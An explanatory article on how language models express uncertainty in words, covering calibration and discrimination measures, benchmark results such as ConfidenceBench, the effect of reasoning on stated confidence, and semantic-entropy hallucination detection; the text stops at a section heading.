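# How language models can say in words that an answer may be wrong

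## What it means for a language model to state its uncertainty

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, and some of that text is false. Verbalized uncertainty is wording in the reply that warns the reader it may be wrong, such as a percentage, "probably" or "I don't know". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found no papers on verbalized uncertainty from before 2022 and 53 since. Engineers also estimate a model's uncertainty by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its text, or by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers, but people using a chat window normally see none of this.

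A language model can be wrong far more often than it warns that it might be. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. According to Ulmer and colleagues, ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a model can make fewer errors without getting better at flagging the ones that remain.

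### How a false answer comes out fluent

A model handles text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or a couple of digits. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe the basic step in generating text. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. The process then repeats with the new token added to the text. A temperature setting controls how often the software draws less probable tokens.

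The probability of a complete answer is the product of the steps. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write it, for a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, as

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

In an invented example, a user asks a model for the birth year of a little-known architect. In ten separate runs, the model answers 1961 six times, 1964 three times and 1958 once. If the model splits a year into two tokens, it might assign a probability of 0.98 to "19" and then 0.61 to "61", which makes the probability of "1961" about 0.60.

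The model draws 1958 in the same way as 1961, without checking either year against a record of births, and states both in the same grammar and tone. A reader who gets the one reply in ten that gives 1958 therefore cannot tell that it is wrong. The usual name for such an output is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers dispute whether a clearly hedged error also counts.

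In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation for why language models make false statements. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text rarely misspells anything, but birthdays follow no pattern. A model that generated only valid statements could also sort valid statements from invalid ones, and no method can do that reliably for arbitrary facts missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, after initial training, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting. They also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts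 appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Later training could teach the model to hold back, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing scores better.

### Where the signal comes from and who can read it

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts signals of a model's uncertainty into four groups: token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, internal activations, and the model's assessment of its answer.

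A language model produces token probabilities with every answer, but there is more than one way to turn them into a confidence. Multiplying them gives longer answers smaller products because there are more factors, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. For the two tokens of "1961", the product is 0.60 and its square root is 0.77, and neither is the official confidence figure.

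Limited access to token probabilities is the larger obstacle. Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned token probabilities on request, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Developers' complaints suggest that newer models do not offer more access. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's forum reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not return token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Two forum threads are weak evidence of a trend, but anyone building a detector that uses token probabilities should check whether they will still be available next year.

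Repeated sampling needs no special access, but it takes ten calls instead of one. The simplest score is the majority answer's share of the samples, which is 6/10, or 0.6, in the architect example. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses this score and calls it self-consistency. Semantic entropy is a more refined score that measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

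Internal activations are the numbers that pass between the network's layers while it produces an answer. A small classifier trained on them can sometimes tell factual answers from hallucinated ones. Because this method requires running the model on one's own machines, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, expect it to appeal more to in-house teams than to outside validators.

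The words of an answer are the only signal every user can read. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that autonomous agents acting on a model's output usually get only the text, as human users do.

Ulmer and colleagues distinguish two ways of producing a statement of uncertainty, which look identical to the reader. In the first, a separate method produces the estimate and the sentence reports it. For example, software could run the architect question ten times, count six matching answers and insert "60%". In the second, the model generates the estimate and the sentence together. The "60%" then consists of tokens drawn the same way as "1961", and it need not match the six in ten. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse. For models trained to follow instructions, the stated confidence is sometimes the better guide.

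### The forms the words can take

The same state of doubt about the architect can come out in at least five ways.

- A percentage: "1961. I am 60% confident."
- A hedge, meaning a word or phrase that weakens the claim: "The birth year is probably 1961."
- A list of alternatives: "Most likely 1961, perhaps 1964, with a small chance of 1958."
- A reason for doubt: "I think 1961, but I have little information on this architect and may be mixing up two dates."
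- Abstention: "I don't know this architect's birth year."

The five ways of stating uncertainty carry different amounts of information. The list keeps nearly all the information in the ten samples and includes specific years the user can check. The percentage keeps the strength of the leading answer but omits 1964. Abstention omits even 1961, which deprives the user of the answer if that year was right but keeps them from relying on it if it was wrong. A stated reason could be the most useful of the five because the user can learn from it what to do next, but it is also the hardest to check, since a model can make up a plausible reason as easily as a plausible date.

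Hedges are the vaguest way to state uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean something likelier when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Numbers can mislead too. Listeners hear 60 as a round figure and 52 as an exact one, so a model that prints "63%" implies a precision it very probably lacks.

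In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks them to express uncertainty in conversational language and to give percentages only if the user or developer requests them. It suggests "I don't know" when there is no leading guess and "I think" when there is one with a decent chance of being wrong. The architect would get "I think 1961". According to Ulmer and colleagues, most of the research literature studies only numbers. Much of what researchers have established about verbalized confidence therefore concerns a form that OpenAI tells its models to avoid by default.

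### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

If a model states its confidence as a percentage, that confidence can be scored exactly. For each answer, all the standard scores use a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict of right or wrong.

Calibration is a match between confidence and results: among the answers that carry a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

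ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over individual answers rather than bins, where p is the model's confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives 1961 a confidence of 0.6, the squared error is 0.16 when 1961 is right and 0.36 when it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.95, the squared error for the wrong answer would be about 0.90. Lower is better for both measures.

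Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and each get six right.

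| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

A model that always states 60% confidence and gets six of ten answers right is perfectly calibrated. But its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because right and wrong answers all get the same score and the AUROC is at chance. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use this case to show that calibration does not imply discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and argue that eliminating hallucinations takes both.

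The 80-or-40 model is just as well calibrated, and its stated confidence helps the user tell right answers from wrong ones. If we pair each of its right answers with each of its wrong ones, the right answer ranks higher in 12 of the 24 pairs, ties in 10 and ranks lower in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found similar values, mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, across methods and models.

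The 95-or-85 model fails in the opposite way. It ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so someone who knew to distrust everything below 90% would catch every error. But a user who takes "85%" at face value will be wrong every time. The model's ECE also depends on how the confidences are binned. Putting both levels into one bin lowers it from 0.37 to 0.31, with no change in the model. AUROC does not detect the miscalibration because, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, it depends only on the order of the confidences. Raising the 80-or-40 model's figures to 95 and 55 leaves its AUROC at 0.71 but increases its ECE from 0 to 0.15.

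Researchers disagree on which measure to trust. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, on the grounds that self-reported confidence is often on a distorted scale and the ordering should be tested instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. They prefer the Brier score to ECE because a model minimizes it only by giving the true frequencies. The always-60% model's Brier score, for example, would have risen from 0.24 to 0.33 if it had printed 90% instead. *CALIBER* (2026) reports all three measures. The choice depends on the use. Software that sends the least certain answers to a human checker needs only the order, but a person reading "60%" in a chat needs the number to match how often such answers are right and to vary from one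 answer to the next.

Published calibration figures are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Matching the world and matching the model

Every measure so far requires an answer key, but a model's wording can also be compared with the model's own state. Yona and colleagues call a model's uncertainty faithful when the confidence in its wording agrees with its intrinsic confidence, which is roughly the chance that it would give a compatible answer if asked again. On this reading, "I am confident" is a prediction about the model's next answer, and it can be faithful even if the answer is wrong.

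Suppose the certificate gives 1964. The reply "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" then has the wrong year for the architect, but it is faithful to the model, which produces 1961 in six runs out of ten. "It was 1964, without question" has the right year but is unfaithful, because the model produces 1964 only three times in ten. A user who gets this second reply is lucky, since the next user to ask the same question will probably get a wrong year.

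Faithfulness seems achievable as a goal because, although no model can contain every fact, a model does contain the information needed to report that it would give the same answer six times in ten. Faithfulness also applies to each answer, while calibration describes only a set of answers. However, a model could learn to sound uncertain without reporting its actual uncertainty, a concern Yona and colleagues raise. For example, it might hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, even if its sampled answers all agree.

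The other problem is more serious for users. If all ten runs had given 1961, a perfectly faithful model would have stated that year confidently and still been wrong. Sampling-based detectors would also miss the error, because the ten answers would agree. Pesaranghader and Li suggest using ECE to address such confident errors. ECE can reveal that a model is overconfident in general, but calculating it requires the correct answers, and it cannot identify the architect's birth year as one of the errors. Faithful wording therefore helps users only to the extent that the model's consistent answers are also correct.

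### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

The 6–3–1 split, treated so far as a sign of missing knowledge, could also come from an ambiguous question. Suppose two architects have the same name, one born in 1961 and the other in 1964. Then nine of the ten answers are correct for one or the other. The confidence figure is 0.6 in both cases, but the helpful reply for a gap in knowledge is "I do not recall the year", while for an ambiguous name it is "It depends on which of the two you mean".

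Theorists usually distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data or the task. Ambiguity fits this scheme awkwardly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense classify it as aleatoric and recommend abstention. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) objects that the user can clear up an ambiguous question in one sentence, so the model should ask for clarification, and should abstain or search only when it lacks knowledge. For a chat assistant, that seems the better advice. OpenAI's Model Spec sometimes recommends a simpler approach. When asked about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for the city in New York and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester.

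*Why Don't You Know?* also tested whether existing methods can handle the difference. It took questions with several right answers and turned them into 539 matched sets. Each set has one version with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and one without the context needed to answer it. The paper tested 16 uncertainty methods on five models from 2024 and 2025 and scored how well each method ranked good responses above bad ones, with 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking.

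All 16 methods did worse when the uncertainty came from anything besides missing knowledge. Verbalized confidence fell the most, from 0.61 on single-answer questions, the second-best score, to 0.26 on questions with several valid answers, the worst. Semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43 between the same two sets. Mixing the ambiguous questions in with the single-answer ones lowered verbalized confidence to 0.42 and semantic entropy to 0.44. Several valid answers make a model look more uncertain than it should, while missing context makes it look less uncertain than it should, and it settles on one reading of the question with apparent confidence.

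## Asking models for a percentage: the ConfidenceBench test

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They graded the replies with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome.

### The questions, the prompt and the baseline

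ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in four groups of 50. The first author wrote them without help from a language model and keeps them private, so that they do not end up in training data.

- Spatial reasoning: someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down onto a table. Where is the marble?
- High-precision mathematics: take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round.
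- Word lookup: which word comes fifth in the seventh chapter of the second Harry Potter book?
- Unknowable: what colour was the kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026?

Models were prompted to answer each question with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model went through all the questions three times.

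Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence is right a quarter of the time, with a squared error of 0.75² = 0.5625, and wrong the rest of the time, with a squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625. The benchmark's random baseline is therefore an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875. Refusals and unreadable replies count as random guesses at 25%. Most refusals came on the word-lookup questions, where some models declined to quote copyrighted books.

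Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a score worse than 0.1875 doesn't necessarily mean a model is badly calibrated. The always-60% model from the earlier example is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, which is also worse than 0.1875. A fairer comparison is the score a model would get by stating its average accuracy every time, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The table gives this figure for eight of the models and for a human volunteer.

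| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if always stating own accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.110 |
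| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6's confidence figures are very informative, since they lower its score from 0.182 to 0.103. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures add no information, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better if it had given 55% all 200 times. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

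ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. At the top of the table the evidence for this is thin. Opus 4.6 comes first only before rounding, and Gemini's score varied by about 0.012 from run to run. The point is much clearer lower down. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 but had a clearly better Brier score, 0.145 against 0.183.

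The human volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. One person is a weak human baseline, but the models have probably caught up a good deal. An older online leaderboard, also called ConfidenceBench, used a different scoring rule, with scores from −10,000 to 1,000. On that leaderboard, a human tester scored 397, Claude 3.5 Sonnet −574 and GPT-4o −2,038.

On the unknowable questions, the better models mostly stated 25%, as the prompt suggests for a guess, but were right far more often than that. Guessing could not have done so well if all four options had been equally plausible. Perhaps the true answers sounded more likely than the invented ones. In that case, the models' apparent underconfidence here is partly due to a flaw in the questions.

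### From training to prompting

The first attempt to get calibrated confidence in words relied on training. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used GPT-3 on 21 kinds of arithmetic task. They measured how often it was right on each type of addition and subtraction problem, and used that rate as the confidence label for every problem of that type. If GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, all its answers to that type were labelled "30%", whether they were right or wrong.

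After training the model on about 10,000 such examples, Lin and colleagues tested it on unfamiliar problems, where its skill at stating confidence carried over unevenly. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its Brier score was 0.220, better than the 0.341 for a constant confidence carried over from the training problems. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than GPT-3's token probabilities (0.104).

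A year later, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for the probability that their answers were correct, without extra training. They compared this probability with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.024, against 0.078 for the samples. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration further. On science exam questions, asking for four guesses instead of one cut GPT-4's error from 0.201 to 0.056.

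In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, whether or not their answers were right. GPT-4's AUROC averaged 0.627 over eight datasets, not far above the 0.5 expected from random scores. The researchers also tried five prompts, including ones that asked for step-by-step reasoning, several guesses, or a judgment of the answer in a separate chat, but none was consistently best.

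The two papers seem to disagree about whether asking beats sampling, but much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 once for several guesses, its calibration was about as good as when they used the agreement among five sampled answers (ECE of 0.178 and 0.187, respectively). But sampling was better at picking out the errors, with an AUROC of 0.730 compared with 0.652 for the single request.

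Later work only partly supports Tian and colleagues. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared seven models on exam questions in English and African languages. Stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was clearly worse in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429 for token probability. A prompt that works in English may therefore give much worse calibrated figures to users who write in other languages.

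### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

The overconfidence that Xiong and colleagues found persists on average, but it depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six question sets and registered their main analyses in advance. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

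Difficulty is hard to measure, because questions that people find hard may be easy for a model. Michael and colleagues got around this with LifeEval, a test in which the true probability is known. The prompt might describe an American man who has lived to at least 25, and ask for his age at death and the chance that the guess is within five years. Other versions use one, ten or twenty years. US life tables then give the correct confidence for a guess of age k and a margin of r years:

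p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that the man lives to age i, given the age he has already reached, and qᵢ is the chance that he dies at that age. The margin changes only the question's difficulty.

With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and have long observed it in people. It arises if confidence changes less than accuracy does between hard and easy questions, so it needs no special explanation such as vanity.

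The same pattern appears in the ordinary question sets. GPT-4o answered 36% of a set of law-school logic puzzles correctly, with an average confidence of 86%, while OpenAI's o3 answered 98% of SAT reading questions correctly, with an average confidence of 76%. A single overall figure such as "9 points overconfident" therefore depends as much on the mix of questions as on the models.

Michael and colleagues made some choices after registration. They switched LifeEval's scoring to the life-table probabilities, a sensible change that they disclose. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. The number is small, but in these replies the models expressed doubt the way people usually do.

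### Whether reasoning improves the number

On LifeEval, reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Some of the reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. When Michael and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning, it found strong evidence of specific table values in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and half of o3's. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.040 with such evidence in only one of its 751 replies.

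Chat and reasoning models differ in many other ways, so a better test compares models built on the same base model. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, pairing six reasoning models with ordinary versions and testing them on six datasets. The reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, although their accuracy was almost the same.

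The count of 33 may be unreliable, because the main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. In a supplementary test with separate figures for Qwen3, thinking still cut its ECE on trivia from 0.169 to 0.079, so the overall conclusion probably holds.

Yoon and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning itself causes the gain. First they cut off the chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer immediately. The reasoning models' confidence generally became better calibrated as more of the chain was kept. The ordinary models showed no steady improvement, and some got worse. This fits Tian and colleagues' earlier finding that step-by-step prompting did not improve calibration in the models of 2023.

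Next they edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, using GPT-4.1 for the finer cuts, and had the model state its confidence again on the basis of what was left. These are the results on trivia questions:

| Reasoning left in place | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| All but the passage assessing its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| All but phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
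| Only the steps that support the final answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and the backtracking harmed the confidence estimates most, while accuracy hardly changed. Removing the model's explicit assessment of its confidence had little effect. The edited text may lead to a high number because it reads like a one-sided case for the answer. That is still a causal effect of the reasoning, and the lower AUROC suggests that the deleted passages contained real information about which answers were wrong.

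In a third test, adding three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning to the prompt improved calibration in ordinary models as well. Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning did not reliably help, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length.

Some evidence suggests that more reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a test on 300 prediction-market questions, found an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, with comparable accuracy. These are different models, so the gap may have little to do with reasoning. But reasoning plausibly helps less with future events, because a model can build a persuasive argument that it has no way to check. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with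 standard and 0.121 with high, so raising the effort above standard brought no further improvement.

### The wording, the scale and the habit of answering "95%"

The form of the request can affect calibration more than reasoning does. In their main test, Yoon and colleagues offered ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". When they asked for a bare probability instead, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on trivia rose from 0.042 to 0.184, which was worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5's ECE with the labelled ranges. With labels but no numbers, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.059.

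Asking for several guesses worked well for Tian and colleagues, but it is no longer a safe recommendation. In Yoon and colleagues' study, asking for four guesses raised the ECE of all four ordinary models on both factual datasets. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that a related method, in which the model divides 100% among the candidate answers, improved calibration on several datasets but worsened it for a small Qwen model on olympiad mathematics.

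Models still mostly give a few high, round numbers, as they did in 2023. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that three values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's figures. GPT-5.2 stated 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

A model that states the same confidence for every answer can score well or badly depending on the test. If it always states 95%, its Brier score is about 0.05 when it answers 95% of the questions correctly and 0.36 when it answers 60% correctly. The number doesn't help anyone find the errors in either case. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4 stated 100% for every answer on school mathematics. It was right 93.6% of the time, so its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064.

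Dai and Wang changed the scale to try to stop models from favouring a few high numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better than 0 to 100 in every model, though the gains were modest. On their measure of how fully confidence reflects a model's ability, where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models' answers still clustered near the top. A 95 on that scale equals only 87.5% on the usual one, so the models seem to have been repeating a favourite number instead of converting an estimate to the new scale.

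Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score in ConfidenceBench but was the second-worst calibrated of the six models Dai and Wang tested, so a model's result on one test can be a poor guide to its result on another. The two tests used different questions and different prompts. ConfidenceBench's prompt explains what 25 and 50 mean, while Dai and Wang explained only the two ends of the scale. Nobody has separated the effect of the questions from the effect of the prompts, but anyone who wants usable percentages should at least explain the middle of the scale and try the prompt on their own kind of question.

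### The newest results

Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable test of any model released since September 2026. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) has the latest results, which cover question-answering agents from six labs. Their models were released shortly before that date and include Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the agents' 167 wrong answers, 120 came with a stated confidence above 80, and only 15 with one below 50. Answers at 90–100% confidence were right far less often than those figures imply, which is stronger evidence of miscalibration than the error counts alone, since a model that is nearly always right at 95% also makes its few errors at 95%.

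In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a model's forecasts of its own success in research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra had to pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, choosing only ones where it rated its chance of success at 50% or more, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13, mostly because those were already solved or badly formulated, and had the model attempt the other 87. Its average stated chance was 62%, but it solved 9, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem.

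Part of this overconfidence comes from the design, because a model picking the problems that look most solvable to it will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The model was also forecasting the outcome of weeks of work, which is harder than judging an answer it has already given. Even so, its percentages ranked the conjectures usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. These rates are rough because there were only nine successes, but a mathematician deciding where to use computing time would have done better by following the ranking than by picking at random.

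## Detecting hallucinations by sampling: semantic entropy

Sampling-based detectors compare a model's repeated answers instead of asking how sure it is, which gets around its habit of answering "95%". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the best-known version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). It targets one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation, where the false answer is also arbitrary, so another run may produce a different one. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one run and wrongly answer "KRAS G12D" on the next.

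### From ten answers to one number

The method has four steps.

1. The software asks the question ten times at a temperature of 1, high enough for less probable answers to appear. It also draws one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which stands for the model's best answer and is the one that counts as right or wrong in the tests.
2. It groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither can be true without the other. A second language model, GPT-3.5, judges this with the question in view, which lets "1961" and "The architect was born in 1961" share a group.
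3. It estimates each group's probability by adding up the probabilities of the answers in it and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. Where token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete variant uses each group's share of the ten answers.
4. It computes the entropy over the groups, which is higher the more widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p × ln p

The architect's ten answers form three groups, with shares of 0.6 for 1961, 0.3 for 1964 and 0.1 for 1958. The discrete variant gives

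H = −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten matching answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30.

The entropy depends on the minority answers as well as the leading one. If the other four runs had each given a different year, the majority share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.23. This dependence isn't always an advantage. An even split between 1961 and 1964 has an entropy of only 0.69, so it looks less uncertain than the 6–3–1 split, even though neither year has a majority.

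Without the second step, the method would measure how much the wording varies. A model that gave 1961 ten times in ten different sentences would score 2.30 instead of 0. But the grouping can go wrong. Llama 2, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" on one run and "1 October 1998" on two others. The year doesn't entail the day, so the answers fell into separate groups and the method flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

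### The test on 30 combinations of model and task

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models (three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B) on 400 questions from each of five sets. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, questions from Google searches, and school mathematics. The models had to answer from memory in one sentence, and GPT-4 compared their answers with the answer key.

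Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations. Three other methods did clearly worse:

- Naive entropy, which uses the probabilities of whole sentences without grouping them by meaning, scored 0.691.
- P(True), which shows the model its sampled answers and reads off the probability it assigns to "True" for the main one, scored 0.698.
- A classifier trained on the model's activations to predict right and wrong answers scored 0.687.

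The discrete variant did about as well as the full method. This matters because it doesn't need token probabilities, which fewer providers now return. Results stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. However, P(True) improved with model size, so semantic entropy's lead over it might be smaller in today's much larger models.

Farquhar and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the test counted every wrong answer, including errors the method isn't designed to catch. That is fair, but 0.79 is the relevant figure for a user who wants to avoid all wrong answers.

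Longer texts need more work, because two biographies can differ merely in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average entropy over the six questions. Checking the 21 paragraphs took 2,700 short answers, plus the calls that produced the questions.

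This procedure detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True), which did slightly better only after the most suspicious fifth of the claims were discarded. But biographies remain difficult. Yona and colleagues cite later tests on biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, in which the AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.72.

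### Token probabilities, SelfCheckGPT and probes

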